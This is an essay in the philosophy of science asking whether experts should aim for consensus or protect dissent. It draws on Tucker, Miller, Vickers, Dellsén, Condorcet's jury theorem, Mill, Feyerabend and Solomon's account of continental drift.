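# Scientific Consensus and Organized Dissent: Should Experts Aim to Agree?

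## What consensus and dissent mean among experts

A scientific consensus is the agreement of nearly all the relevant experts on a claim, such as that HIV causes AIDS or that human activity is warming the climate. Public bodies rely heavily on such agreement. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, publishes statements of what experts agree on, and courts look to consensus when opposing sides call experts who disagree. Philosophers of science disagree about how far this reliance is justified, and about whether experts should try to agree or should protect dissent so that rival hypotheses remain under consideration.

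The philosopher Boaz Miller describes two conflicting intuitions about consensus in *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*. The first is that agreement doesn't make a claim true. In 1897 the Indiana House of Representatives passed a bill that would have given pi a new value, but the vote didn't change pi. Galileo contradicted the common wisdom of his day and was right. The second intuition is that for every Galileo there have been hundreds of contrarians who were wrong and are now forgotten. People remember the lone dissenters who won, so the famous cases are a poor guide to how often such dissenters are right.

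Both intuitions are old. Miller recounts in *When is consensus knowledge based?* that the Roman physician Galen thought philosophers' endless quarrels showed they lacked the kind of knowledge mathematicians had. Kant thought metaphysics had not yet become a science because metaphysicians could not agree. John Stuart Mill, by contrast, argued that people need dissenters to correct their views when they are wrong and to justify them when they are right.

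### Three separate questions

Much confusion comes from combining three questions that need separate answers: whether consensus is evidence that a claim is true, whether experts should aim for it, and how a field should treat people who dissent.

The philosopher Aviezer Tucker (2003), in *The epistemic significance of consensus*, argues that consensus is, under the right conditions, a fallible sign that the people who agree know something, but he denies that it is a goal in itself. Peter Vickers, another philosopher of science, sees an outright conflict between using consensus as evidence and aiming for it. According to Miller's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge*, Vickers considers a claim safe from future revision (that the earth has an iron core, for instance) when at least 95 percent of a large, international and diverse scientific community agree on it. But he doesn't want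 scientists to aim for that threshold, because they may reach it by pressuring the holdouts, and then the figure is worthless as evidence.

"Aiming for consensus" is ambiguous, because agreement can build up unplanned as results come in, or a group can set out to produce it. Nerlich (2015) noticed speakers at a conference shifting from one meaning to the other. Someone can welcome unplanned agreement and still distrust agreement negotiated by a committee. In *Consensus versus dissent*, the sociologist Steve Fuller traces scientists' wish for everyone to agree to Christianity and Islam, which hold that the truth is not fully realized until everybody accepts it. On his account, science inherited a secular version of this idea.

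How to treat dissenters remains a practical question however the other two are answered. Someone who is certain that HIV causes AIDS still has to decide whether journals should print papers by those who deny it, and whether anyone should reply to them. Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann warn, in work that Miller reviews, that citizens or officials who refuse to act until scientists present a united front may silence legitimate dissent and demand a level of agreement that science can rarely reach.

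### Majority, consensus, unanimity, dissent

A majority is more than half of the relevant experts. A consensus is nearly all of them, which leaves room for a few dissenters, and unanimity means there are none. The climate figures show the difference. Dellsén, in *Consensus versus Unanimity*, cites a well-known count of abstracts in climate journals: of those that took a position on whether humans are contributing to global warming, 97.1% endorsed the idea, 1.9% rejected it and 1.0% were explicitly uncertain. That is a consensus and falls short of unanimity. (It is also a count of abstracts and not of people, so a productive author weighs more than a quiet one, and papers that took no position drop out.)

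Dissent means openly rejecting the view most experts in a field hold, or working against it. Experts who are undecided or keep their doubts private are not dissenters on this definition. The 1.0% in the climate count are therefore not dissenters, although Dellsén groups them with those who reject the theory because he wants to know how many experts fail to endorse it. Dissent is organized when an institution deliberately protects, funds or assigns it so that a rival view gets a hearing. A committee does this on a small scale when it appoints a member to attack its draft report.

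Dissent also needs a prevailing view to oppose, and some fields have none. Andler (2013), in *Dissensus in science as a fact and as a norm*, uses "dissensus" for incompatible theories that coexist over a long period, a state that philosophers have traditionally regarded as either a rare accident or a stage on the way to consensus. Miller gives a current example, the controversy between generative linguists and psycholinguists, where neither camp is a fringe of the other.

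All of these terms depend on who counts as a relevant expert, and that judgment can be badly wrong. In May 2020 Israel's National Security Council formed a panel to advise on the way out of the coronavirus crisis, and most of its members were physicists who had never worked on health. Miller uses the panel to argue that a fine record in physics does not make someone an expert on health. Even if the panel had been unanimous, its view would not have been a consensus of experts on epidemics.

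### Believing, accepting and pursuing

"Agreeing with a theory" can mean several things, including believing it and being willing to work with it. For most of the nineteenth century, many chemists worked with John Dalton's theory that matter is made of atoms while doubting it. Whitt (1990), in *Theory Pursuit*, quotes the chemist Edward Frankland, who did not want to be taken for a "blind believer" in atoms but had used the theory, and planned to keep using it, "as a useful ladder".

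Believing the atomic theory means holding that it is true, which Frankland declined to do. Accepting it means using it as a working premise, so that a chemist reasons as if there were atoms when working out what a compound contains. Pursuing it means spending research effort on developing or testing it. A chemist might accept the theory without pursuing it, relying on atomic weights in every calculation but never doing research on atoms, or might pursue it for ten years without yet relying on it for anything. Judgments about pursuit can also be quite practical. In the 1880s the chemist Jacobus van 't Hoff judged the kinetic-molecular theory, which explains heat and pressure by the motion of molecules, by the results it had produced. He compared it to an investment that barely paid the going 4% rate of interest, and decided it was not worth making.

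The terminology is inconsistent. Whitt writes "accept" for holding a theory true, which is belief in the sense used here. McKaughan and Elliott (2015) complain in *Cognitive attitudes and values in science* that philosophers have used "belief" and "acceptance" to mark a bewildering variety of distinctions. In Jonathan Cohen's version, which is among the most influential today, belief is mostly involuntary, whereas acceptance is a policy people choose of treating a claim as true in their reasoning, whether or not it feels true.

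Because acceptance is a choice, it can properly depend on the stakes. McKaughan and Elliott borrow an example from Keith Frankish in which a man believes that the gun in his desk drawer is unloaded, and somebody offers him a small sum to point it at a person he loves and pull the trigger. He can reasonably refuse to rely on his belief while still holding it. Similarly, a panel of engineers could plan for a flood that most of them think will never come.

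Tucker writes of consensus on beliefs, but Miller argues that scientific consensus is a kind of acceptance, since a group can let a claim stand as its position while some members privately doubt it. His historical example is the eighteenth-century theory that heat is an invisible fluid called caloric. Some scientists who used the theory thought the fluid was real and others treated it as a convenient device, but all were committed to reasoning with it. Scientists also keep theories with known failures when they have nothing better, and sometimes choose a theory because it is easier to work with. They do not have to think the theory is literally true in either case.

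Miller seems right about much of working science. Dellsén's *Disagreement and Consensus in Science* notes that scientists use a consensus theory as background when they test other theories, and they need only accept the theory to do this. But Dellsén adds that they also present the theory to laypeople as true, and laypeople will probably infer that the scientists believe it. The way a consensus is measured therefore matters, because a survey of experts' private beliefs and a review of their textbooks could give different results for the same field in the same year.

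Even if every expert in a field believed the same theory, it could still be a mistake for all of them to work on it.

### When does a consensus exist?

Miller reads Tucker's 2003 article as saying that experts have a consensus only when there is no dissent at all among them. Tucker does not expect the whole world to agree, since some people still deny that the earth is round, but he thinks it is reasonable to expect complete agreement from a community of experts. Dellsén reads the article the same way and remarks that he uses the term "unanimity" for what Tucker calls consensus.

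Tucker is more relaxed about dissent in his later book, *Our Knowledge of the Past*. In a passage that Godfrey (2025) quotes in *How to Recognize a Trustworthy Consensus*, he writes that some disagreement does not matter as long as those who agree are diverse and the dissenters are alike enough for a shared bias to explain their dissent. His example is creationism, whose supporters he describes as almost all American Protestants of one persuasion, while people of many faiths and none accept evolution.

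That is more workable, but both versions depend heavily on deciding whose dissent counts. A field can always reach complete agreement among its experts by no longer calling the dissenters experts. Tucker recognizes the danger of leaving this choice to professional bodies, and cites the German universities under the Nazis, which rejected relativity.

By Miller's own test, a consensus exists when institutions have built the view into their work and dissent from it is marginal. The test doesn't require every scientist to agree, because he argues that somebody will always dissent in a large enough community, and he doubts that any wide agreement in the history of science has ever been complete. For example, a few scientists deny that HIV causes AIDS, but universities teach that it does, doctors and researchers base treatment and prevention on it, and the deniers find it extremely hard to get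 a challenge under way. It would be odd to say that their dissent rules out a consensus.

The climate literature gives another reason to prefer Miller's test. The historian of science Naomi Oreskes sorted abstracts found by searching for "global climate change", and none were skeptical. In the count that Dellsén cites, 1.9% rejected the theory. If a single expert dissenter is enough to undo a consensus, there was a consensus in Oreskes's sample but not in the other, and the difference might be due only to which papers each search turned up. On Miller's test, both samples point to a consensus.

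Sorting papers by hand is slow and depends on the sorter's judgment. The sociologists Uri Shwed and Peter Bearman tried to avoid this with an algorithm that looks for clusters in the network of citations among papers, on the assumption that a citation is more likely to signal agreement than disagreement. Miller reports that Jeroen Bruggeman and colleagues objected, having found that different clusters appear when approving citations are separated from critical ones. Shwed and Bearman have replied, but if the objection holds, a human reader still has to separate the citations.

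Dissent can be marginal because the evidence is overwhelming or because the dissenters are afraid, and Miller's test does not distinguish between the two. Soviet biologists who did not support Trofim Lysenko's theory of adaptation risked the Gulag, so his theory would have easily passed the test. The test can establish that a consensus exists, but whether that consensus deserves trust depends on further conditions, such as the absence of coercion.

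Agreement also varies in depth. Fuller distinguishes essential from accidental consensus, and counts only the essential kind as genuine. In an essential consensus, a group decides on something together, with shared standards of evidence and relevance. In an accidental one, individuals arrive at the same belief separately, each for their own reasons. Opinion polls are the standard example of accidental consensus. Pollsters do not check that everyone understood the question in the same way, and they can raise or lower the level of agreement by rewording the question.

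Miller agrees with Fuller up to this point, but they disagree about how much has to be shared. For Fuller, scientists who share only their equations and standards of evidence have an accidental consensus, because they can interpret the same equations in deeply different ways without this becoming apparent until later. He supports this with a logical argument, which Miller reconstructs. Any one scientist's reasons for the agreed view are probably consistent, but because scientists interpret the view differently, their combined reasons are probably contradictory. According to the argument, a consensus that rests on contradictory reasons is irrational.

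Miller answers that the pooled reasons for *believing* the theory may well clash, but the scientists only need compatible reasons for accepting it, which means adopting it as a premise. A modest common aim, such as fitting the observations, can supply those reasons. His example is quantum mechanics, where physicists disagree about what the theory implies about the world. Some hold that there are many worlds, others that hidden variables lie behind the measurements. But they all represent the state of a system as a vector in the same kind of mathematical space, and they all accept what follows from the calculations. The consensus covers only the empirical content that every interpretation shares.

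This works well for physics, where anyone who adopts the formalism must accept the same derivations. Miller thinks it extends to analytic chemistry. It is much less reassuring where experts share only words. Miller himself cites the document that a United Nations population conference adopted in Cairo in 1994. According to Saul Halfon, who studied it, the participants standardized their demographic data but left terms such as "family planning" and "reproductive rights" open to different readings, so that they could act as if they agreed. Fuller's worry is fair in such cases, and it applies to any panel that votes on a sentence without first agreeing on what it means.

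### Four positions

Philosophers have taken four main positions on consensus and dissent, and each would lead to different advice for a panel of experts. Those who treat consensus as evidence, including Tucker and Miller, would have the panel report who agrees, how varied they are and whether anyone pressured them. Solomon (2001), in *Consensus in Science*, argues that science has often progressed without consensus and that philosophers should work out an epistemology of dissent, meaning an account of when disagreement is rational. A panel that followed her would set out what each rival theory has achieved and would not have to pick a winner. Philosophers who care most about the division of cognitive labor, which is the spread of a community's researchers over rival theories or methods, would have the panel discuss who should work on what, even if all its members favored the same one. Beatty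 and Moore (2010), in *Should We Aim for Consensus?*, reject unanimity as a standard. They hold that a conclusion gets its authority from the quality of the deliberation behind it, and that a minority nobody can dismiss improves that deliberation. They would ask the members to agree that the discussion had been adequate and to let a conclusion stand for the group, while making their disagreement visible.

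Experts on the risks of artificial intelligence, for example, currently disagree about how likely advanced systems are to cause a catastrophe and what people should do in the meantime.

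## The case that expert agreement is evidence of truth

In 1785, the French philosopher and mathematician Marquis de Condorcet published the oldest mathematical argument for trusting the agreement of many people. Suppose a group votes on a yes-or-no question, such as whether a drug damages the liver, and adopts the majority answer. Condorcet assumed that every member has the same chance of being right, and that this chance is greater than one half. He also assumed independence, meaning that one member's error does not make another's more likely. Under these assumptions, his jury theorem states that the majority's chance of being right rises toward certainty as the group grows.

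For an odd number of members n, the chance that the majority is right is

P = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to k = n

where k is the number of members who are right and C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of n. Take three people who are each right 60% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.6³, or 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 0.432. The majority is therefore right about 65% of the time. With 11 people the figure is about 75%, and with 101 it is about 98%, although no individual has become any better at answering the question. The improvement comes entirely from errors canceling out. It also runs in reverse: if each person is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time. (The theorem covers a single question, and a group that has to vote on several linked premises faces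 further difficulties.)

### Copying and common causes

Suppose that each of the 101 experts is still right 60% of the time, but that on half of all questions they all copy the same textbook, which is also right 60% of the time. On those questions, the majority is right only as often as the textbook. On the other half, the experts judge independently and the majority is right 98% of the time, as before, so overall it is right about 79% of the time. Adding more experts would barely help, because even an infinitely large group could not get past 80%.

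Copying does even more damage when it is spread over all the questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes a classic model in which each person copies an opinion leader with some probability. Suppose each of the 101 experts tosses a coin on every question to decide whether to copy the leader. When the leader is right, about 80% of them vote correctly, because the half who copy are right and so are 60% of the rest. When the leader is wrong, only about 30% vote correctly. The majority sides with the leader almost every time, so it is right 60% of the time, no better than one expert, even though about half the experts think for themselves on any given question.

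Experts can also make the same mistake without copying anyone. If 101 toxicologists work from data on one contaminated batch of a drug, they may all be wrong, even if they vote in secret and never speak to each other. Shared methods and concepts have the same effect. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) remark that real voters "notoriously" violate Condorcet's independence condition, and they prove a more modest theorem that allows for common evidence. In their version, larger groups are still more accurate than small ones, but the reliability of the shared evidence limits how accurate they can be. If that evidence points the wrong way in one case out of ten, even the largest possible group will be right only nine times out of ten.

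This is a reason for experts to examine the evidence themselves rather than take a colleague's word for it. Dellsén's *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy* defends this old ideal for experts, though much recent philosophy has turned against it.

Condorcet's theorem gives an outsider limited help in judging a real scientific consensus. Miller notes how hard it is to know in which cases its conditions hold. Also, independent experts who are each right 60% of the time should split roughly 60 to 40, and they would practically never reach 97% agreement. When a field does reach it, either its members are far more reliable than that on the question at hand, or something besides the truth has brought them together, and an outsider can't tell which from Condorcet's formula.

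### What best explains the agreement?

Philosophers who treat consensus as evidence usually rely on inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the explanation that accounts for the facts better than its rivals do. Miller gives the example of someone who hears squeaking in the kitchen, finds chewed cheese in the cupboard, sees a small hole under it, and infers that there is a mouse. In the same way, an outsider can infer that experts know something if knowledge explains their agreement better than the alternatives do. The experts might instead have been lucky, like someone who reads the right time off a stopped watch. They might share a bias, or the available evidence might mislead all of them. They might also be hiding their disagreements to protect the field's reputation.

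Alvin Goldman, whose argument Miller takes up, proposed that another expert's agreement adds evidence only to the extent that the expert is more likely to agree if the claim is true than if it is false. A guru's followers would agree with him either way, so a thousand of them carry no more weight than he does. An expert who hears a colleague's claim and thinks it through critically adds some evidence by agreeing. But Miller points out that scientists constantly rely on each other's results, and that a group which argues and shares out the work often does better than isolated individuals, so a demand for complete independence would count against some of the best science.

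In his 2003 article, Tucker avoids this problem by looking for independence between groups of experts. He sets three conditions under which shared knowledge is the best explanation of a consensus: nobody coerced the experts, they are a large group, and they are "uniquely heterogeneous", meaning that they have no interest, ideology or bias in common that could explain their agreement instead. He compares this with a controlled experiment. If the people in a test group have nothing in common except the treatment, the treatment probably caused the effect. In a passage that Godfrey quotes, Tucker says the group must be large because a small one can never be varied enough to rule out hidden biases.

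The main objection is that different people can reach the same view by accident, each for their own bad reasons. Solomon argues from history that consensus has no special claim to truth. Miller points to the leaders of the world's orthodox religions, who disagree about the most basic points of doctrine yet all reject homosexuality. Their agreement is no evidence that they are right, even though they are a varied group.

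Tucker replies that such coincidences are improbable. If experts fall into groups with different biases, bias alone can produce a consensus only when every group's bias favors the same conclusion, and the probabilities multiply. With five groups, each with an even chance of favoring a given claim, the probability that all five favor it is 1 in 32. Tucker thinks shared knowledge is far more likely to produce agreement.

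Miller responds that different biases often do favor the same conclusion. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, scientists wrongly agreed that excess acid caused stomach ulcers. Several unconnected influences sustained this error: an eminent researcher had apparently refuted the bacterial theory, physiologists thought the stomach too acidic for bacteria to live in, and drug companies had little to gain from a one-time cure. Knowledge also doesn't reliably produce consensus, since people who know the truth may misunderstand or dislike each other. Finally, Miller objects that Tucker's multiplication gives the probability of *complete* agreement, which is tiny in any large group. If 100 people each have a 95% chance of accepting a claim, there is about a 0.6% chance that all of them accept it, but about a 97% chance that more than 90 do.

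Miller's arithmetic is right, but the result depends mostly on the 95% figure. If biases gave each person only a 60% chance of accepting the claim, more than 90 out of 100 people would almost never accept it. Accidental consensus is therefore a serious possibility when most of the pressures on a field push strongly in the same direction, as they did with ulcers, but unlikely when they conflict. Tucker published a further rebuttal in 2014.

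### Shared meanings, varied evidence, varied people

Miller keeps Tucker's approach but sets different conditions. The experts must mean the same thing by their terms and share basic standards of evidence. Several kinds of evidence must appear to support the claim, and the people who accept it must be socially diverse.

Several kinds of evidence are useful because each method has its own flaws. If the same pattern shows up under different types of microscope, the instrument probably didn't create it. In lawsuits over toxic products, courts similarly hear from epidemiologists, who study exposed people, and from toxicologists, who study animals. Miller thinks Tucker really wanted this variety of evidence. Different groups of scientists usually, but not always, rely on different evidence, so Miller prefers to ask about the evidence directly. He requires only that the evidence *appear* to agree,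 because scientists' many methods of combining studies can give different answers from the same data.

Miller defends the condition of social diversity with an imaginary case. Suppose scientists agree that passive smoking does not raise the risk of lung cancer. Epidemiologists find no significant correlation, chemists find that smoke becomes less carcinogenic in the open air, and the studies don't seem to share any questionable assumption. Then it comes out that tobacco companies supported all of this research. Knowledge no longer looks like the best explanation of the consensus, even though the evidence in the published papers has not changed. Before trusting such a consensus, Miller would want it to include publicly funded researchers as well as industry ones, and non-smokers as well as smokers.

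The example is a strong argument for checking who paid for the research, but a weaker one for diversity in general, because the problem came from the funding and a check on funding would have caught it. Miller answers that nobody can list every bias in advance. He compares diversity to the design of clinical trials, which has to guard against unknown differences between patients as well as known ones. According to Miller's survey of the debate, the philosopher Jacob Stegenga argues instead that more rigorous methods of assessing evidence can limit bias without social diversity, and that too much diversity makes it harder to hold experts to a common assessment.

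Science also made great progress while it excluded most of the world's population, which suggests that diversity isn't necessary. Miller replies that some of the agreement from those years deserved less trust than it got. For example, the anthropologist Emily Martin argued that researchers overlooked the egg's active role in fertilization because they pictured it as a sleeping beauty waiting for a prince. A more varied group might have thought of the alternative sooner. That is a good reason to want diversity in biology and the social sciences, but it is less clear how much it should lower confidence in something like the periodic table.

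### Judging the evidence or counting the experts

Some of Miller's conditions concern the evidence, and others concern the people who agree. In *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change*, Oreskes relies mainly on the evidence. She asks how we know the consensus on global warming isn't wrong, and checks the theory against five hallmarks of reliable science that philosophers have proposed.

The theory has a broad base of observations, including more than 150 years of thermometer records, which show a rise of 0.6 to 0.7°C since the industrial revolution. In the early twentieth century, the chemist Svante Arrhenius correctly predicted that burning fossil fuels would warm the planet. In 1980 the climatologist Suki Manabe correctly predicted that the effects would be strongest first near the poles, where melting ice exposes darker ground and water that absorb more heat. The theory has also survived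 attempts to refute it. Oreskes concedes that climate models are a poor test, because modelers usually adjust a model that fails to match past temperatures and carry on. She gives more weight to the critics' long and unsuccessful search for a serious error. Tree rings, ice cores, boreholes and coral reefs all show the same warming as the thermometers, an agreement that philosophers call consilience. Human activity is the best explanation available. Natural variation is another possible explanation, but it would mean that the rise in carbon dioxide has had a negligible effect, contrary to basic physics.

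This is a persuasive case for the theory, but Miller objects that it doesn't depend on the agreement itself. If only a minority of climate scientists accepted human-caused warming, and most preferred a rival theory with none of the five hallmarks, the minority's theory would still be more credible by Oreskes's reasoning.

The objection is correct about Oreskes's five hallmarks, but her argument may not depend on them alone. She says the relevant question for citizens is whether there is any reason to think the consensus is mistaken, which suggests that agreement creates a presumption that the experts are right and the hallmarks are a check on it. Most readers also can't verify the polar prediction or the tree-ring data themselves, so they rely on expert testimony even for the details.

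Vickers (2022), in *What is future-proof science?*, by contrast, advises against analyzing the scientific evidence at all. He relies entirely on whether at least 95% of scientists would describe a claim as a scientific fact, and argues that no claim to reach this threshold in a large, international and diverse community has ever been overturned. He expects science to keep, for example, the claims that humans evolved from fish and that the Milky Way is a spiral galaxy. His reason, given in *Second level evidence for future-proof science*, is that the evidence for such claims is too vast and specialized for any one scientist to master, and someone who spent years on it would still see it from a single, possibly biased, point of view.

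Newtonian mechanics is the obvious challenge. Almost all nineteenth-century physicists accepted it, and physicists now think it is strictly false, though very accurate at low speeds. Vickers can answer that those physicists were not a diverse community. But he gives no threshold for diversity comparable to his 95% threshold for agreement, and if a defender can disqualify every failed consensus afterward as not diverse enough, the perfect record is much weaker evidence than it seems.

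Vickers (2024), in *Don't we all believe in scientific facts?*, replied to critics of the book in which he set out the criterion. He has also tried to find a practical way to count scientists' opinions. Coda Story reports that in his first attempt he asked colleagues about the color of grass, and that some treated color as a property of the grass while others insisted that only light of certain wavelengths physically exists. The answers were nearly worthless, and Miller's condition on shared meanings is meant to prevent this failure. A later survey asked whether science has put it beyond reasonable doubt that a virus causes COVID-19. According to Durham University's *Professor Peter Vickers uncovers new method to measure global scientific consensus*, 6,807 scientists at 30 institutions in 12 countries answered, a response rate of 33.9%. The university describes this as a record for a large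 global survey of scientists. However, two thirds of those invited did not answer, and with a threshold as high as 95%, a modest difference between respondents and nonrespondents could change the result.

### Why a few dissenters can help

Vickers's criterion allows up to 5% dissent. Dellsén argues that a little dissent can be better than none for a layperson who cannot assess a theory and has only the experts' opinions to go on.

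Dellsén starts from the fact that experts make mistakes. If a hundred of them judge a true theory independently, a few will probably get it wrong, so unanimity would be surprising. Experts also conform, and the pressure to conform is strongest when everyone else agrees. After the physicist René Blondlot announced a new form of radiation, N-rays, in the early twentieth century, several other French physicists reported seeing it too, though it did not exist. A layperson should therefore allow for the possibility of groupthink, by which Dellsén means that once a majority had formed, virtually all the remaining experts adopted its view without regard to the evidence. Groupthink would tend to produce unanimity, so unanimity is a sign of it. If it did occur, the agreement of everyone who joined after the majority formed adds nothing to the case for the theory. A few dissenters are a sign that the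 others were judging for themselves.

Unanimity also means more supporters, however, and the argument needs numbers to show which effect is larger. Dellsén compares how probable a given split of opinion E is if the theory T is true and if it is false. With G for groupthink, the ratio is

[P(E|G) × P(G) + P(E|T, not G) × P(not G)] ÷ [P(E|G) × P(G) + P(E|not T, not G) × P(not G)]

The higher the ratio, the more the split supports the theory. The groupthink term is the same in the numerator and denominator, because conformists would produce the same split whether the theory was true or false.

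In Dellsén's example there are 100 experts, and the layperson already knows that at least 51 accept the theory. The chance of groupthink is 1%. Without it, each of the other 49 experts has a 90% chance of accepting the theory if it is true and a 10% chance if it is false. If the theory is true and there is no groupthink, the chance that all 49 accept it is only about 0.6%, while the chance that exactly 44 do, for a total of 95, is about 18%. Suppose, in round numbers, that groupthink would produce unanimity half the time and exactly five dissenters one time in a hundred, whether or not the theory is true. Unanimity is then about twice as likely if the theory is true as if it is false, while a 95% consensus is about 1,800 times as likely. Dellsén uses different figures for groupthink, but in his version too, support for the theory is strongest when 95 experts accept it, and unanimity supports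 it about as strongly as a majority of 86.

Dellsén acknowledges that the result holds only if dissent is more likely, relative to unanimity, among independent experts than among conformists. He also excludes questions on which experts are now unlikely to err, such as whether the earth is round. He is right to exclude them, because if each of the 49 experts has a 99.9% chance of recognizing a true theory, all of them will do so about 95% of the time, and their unanimity is no cause for concern.

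Dellsén applies the argument to climate change and concludes that 97% agreement is plausibly stronger evidence than 100% would be. He may well be right, but the source of the dissent matters. If an industry pays a scientist to express doubt, that scientist's dissent is very little evidence that the others reached their view independently.

### Agreement by averaging

In 1981 Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner proposed a mathematical model of how rational people could reach agreement. Each person assigns every member of the group, including themselves, a weight based on how much they trust that member's judgment, and each person's weights add up to one. Everyone then replaces their opinion with their weighted average of all the opinions, and the group repeats the process.

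Suppose Ann thinks a claim is 90% likely to be true and Ben thinks it is 30% likely. Ann gives her own opinion a weight of 0.8 and Ben's 0.2. Ben gives his own 0.6 and Ann's 0.4. After one round of averaging, Ann is at 78% and Ben at 54%. After two rounds, they are at about 73% and 64%. If they keep the same weights, the gap shrinks by 60% each round and they converge on 70%, closer to Ann's starting point because Ben trusts her more than she trusts him. A larger group will also converge if every member gives at least some weight to every opinion.

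The model is attractive because it seems inconsistent to respect someone's judgment and then ignore it. Kelly (2006), in *Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, rejects the view that people who respect each other's judgment should keep revising their opinions until they agree. The most serious objection to treating the resulting consensus as evidence is that arithmetic guarantees it. Ann and Ben never run an experiment or exchange reasons. They would reach 70% whether the claim was true or false, so their agreement fails Goldman's test in the same way as the agreement among the guru's followers.

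Tucker and Miller regard the model as irrelevant to real scientific communities. Miller reports that Luca Gasparri disagrees, because he thinks the model describes how experts build trust and combine their beliefs rationally, which Tucker's and Miller's accounts do not. Gasparri has a point if the weights reflect people's track records, because 70% could then be a sensible way to combine what Ann and Ben know. But 70% would still be one estimate, and an outsider who counted Ann and Ben as two experts in agreement would be counting the same information twice. The outsider would learn more from hearing that they started at 90% and 30%.

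## The case that consensus is a social product and not the goal of science

Once Ann and Ben have settled on 70% by averaging, neither has the other to argue with. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that even when a shared opinion is true, people forget the reasons for it if nobody challenges it. They then hold it as a prejudice, Mill thought, and can't answer an objection when one comes. Eventually they may remember only the words and forget what the opinion means.

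Mill made an exception for mathematics, where he thought all the argument was on one side. In the natural sciences, however, some other explanation of the same facts is always possible. His examples were the theory that the sun circles the earth and the theory that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston. Someone who can't say why these theories fail doesn't really know why astronomers and chemists prefer the modern ones. Mill even held that people could be so confident of Newton's physics only because anyone was free to attack it. (Einstein later did, successfully, which rather supports Mill's point.)

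But Mill expected the number of undisputed truths to grow, and he welcomed this. He only wanted teachers to find a substitute for the missing opponents, for instance by arguing the other side themselves. His argument is a good reason to teach the objections to a theory, but it doesn't show that anybody should spend a career on a rejected theory.

The philosopher Paul Feyerabend went further in *Against Method* (1975), claiming that some failures of a theory come to light only when scientists develop a rival that contradicts it. His main example was Brownian motion. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw tiny particles from pollen jiggling endlessly in water. This violates the strict form of the second law of thermodynamics, because the particles keep drawing motion from the heat of water at a uniform temperature. Showing this directly would have required tracing a particle's exact path and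 measuring minute exchanges of heat, which Feyerabend argued was impossible.

Physicists exposed the second law's failure indirectly, through the kinetic theory, which allows small exceptions to the law and which van 't Hoff had judged not worth the effort. In 1905 Einstein used the theory to calculate how far a particle suspended in a liquid should drift in a given time, and Jean Perrin's measurements soon agreed. Feyerabend concluded that scientists should develop theories that conflict with the accepted one even when the accepted one is doing well.

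He may have overstated the case slightly. Henri Poincaré remarked in 1904 that Brownian motion seemed to contradict the second law, so physicists suspected a problem before Einstein's calculation. But Poincaré also had the molecular explanation in mind, and he had only a suspicion, not a measurement. The example shows that testing a theory can require a rival theory, but not how often this happens or how much effort a field should spend on rivals that may lead nowhere.

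Nicholas Rescher's *Pluralism: Against the Demand for Consensus* (1993) starts instead from the differences in people's experience. These give people different evidence, so they can all reason well and still reach different conclusions. Demanding that they agree means asking some of them to abandon what their own evidence supports. Rescher was not a relativist. He thought people could consider their own view correct and still tolerate and cooperate with those who disagreed. The argument is weaker in science than in politics, because scientists can remove much of the difference in evidence by publishing their data. It applies best where scientists weigh the same data differently.

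### Solomon's rule for spreading effort

In *Social Empiricism* (2001), Miriam Solomon tries to say how much dissent a field should have. She thinks philosophers dismissed Mill too easily because they assumed that progress and truth go with consensus. Her theory begins with what she calls decision vectors, which are any influences on which theory a scientist favors. She uses this term instead of "bias" because she thinks the same influence can help science in one situation and harm it in another. The desire for fame, for example, can drive a scientist to do better work or to commit fraud.

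Empirical decision vectors, such as striking data or a successful new prediction, lead scientists to prefer theories with empirical success. Solomon defines empirical success as predicting new phenomena, explaining known ones, or controlling natural processes. Non-empirical decision vectors are all the other causes of preference, including pride, peer pressure, deference to authority, ideology and a taste for simple theories.

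Rolin and Wray (2008), in *Social Empiricism and Science Policy*, set out Miriam Solomon's rules for decision vectors, the factors that influence which theories scientists choose. Across a field, empirical decision vectors should favor each theory in proportion to its empirical successes, and non-empirical ones should favor equally all theories with some empirical success. An individual scientist only has to work on a theory with some empirical success, and may choose it for a non-empirical reason such as vanity.

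Suppose theory A explains eight findings and theory B explains two others that A cannot. The evidence should then favor A about four times as strongly as B, while influences such as pride and fashion should favor both equally, so some researchers will keep working on B. If A comes to explain one of B's two findings, the case for working on B weakens, but it disappears only when A explains the other as well. Solomon therefore thinks a consensus is justified only when one theory has all the empirical successes, and treats consensus as a special case of dissent in which the amount of dissent approaches zero.

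It is questionable whether a rule about dividing effort also applies to consensus. The rule is most plausible as advice about which theories to work on. Nearly all the experts could believe A while a few still worked on B, as Frankland worked with atoms while doubting them. The field would then have both a consensus and a sensible spread of effort. Solomon could answer that few people spend ten years on a theory they think is false, and that stubborn believers usually do this work. That seems true of many fields, but it concerns motivation and doesn't make the consensus on A a mistake.

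### Who accepted continental drift

Solomon's main example is continental drift. In 1915 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener published a book arguing that the continents had once been joined and had moved apart. In *It Isn't The Thought That Counts*, Solomon describes the evidence as mixed. Geological features of South America and southern Africa matched, and fossils and signs of past climates also favored drift. But Wegener proposed that the rigid continents plowed through the ocean floor, which seemed physically impossible.

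Most geologists took sides on continental drift, though an impartial one might have suspended judgment. Those who had done fieldwork in the Southern Hemisphere tended to accept drift, as did those who wanted to use sideways movement to explain how mountains form. Opponents often continued a tradition that explained the earth's features by gradual change. The prestige and mathematics of Harold Jeffreys, a British geophysicist who argued against drift, also impressed many of them.

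Solomon thinks this division was good for geology. Arthur Holmes, a British geologist with Southern Hemisphere experience, had heard a lecture on how convection currents inside the earth might build mountains. He also liked drift because it would release the heat that, according to his research on radioactivity, builds up inside the earth. In 1944 he published a textbook that explained drift by convection currents, a much better mechanism than Wegener's. It became the standard English-language text outside the United States, and the young British geologists who later helped to create plate tectonics learned from it. Geology progressed even though Holmes gave extra weight to his own concerns and his readers started out biased toward drift.

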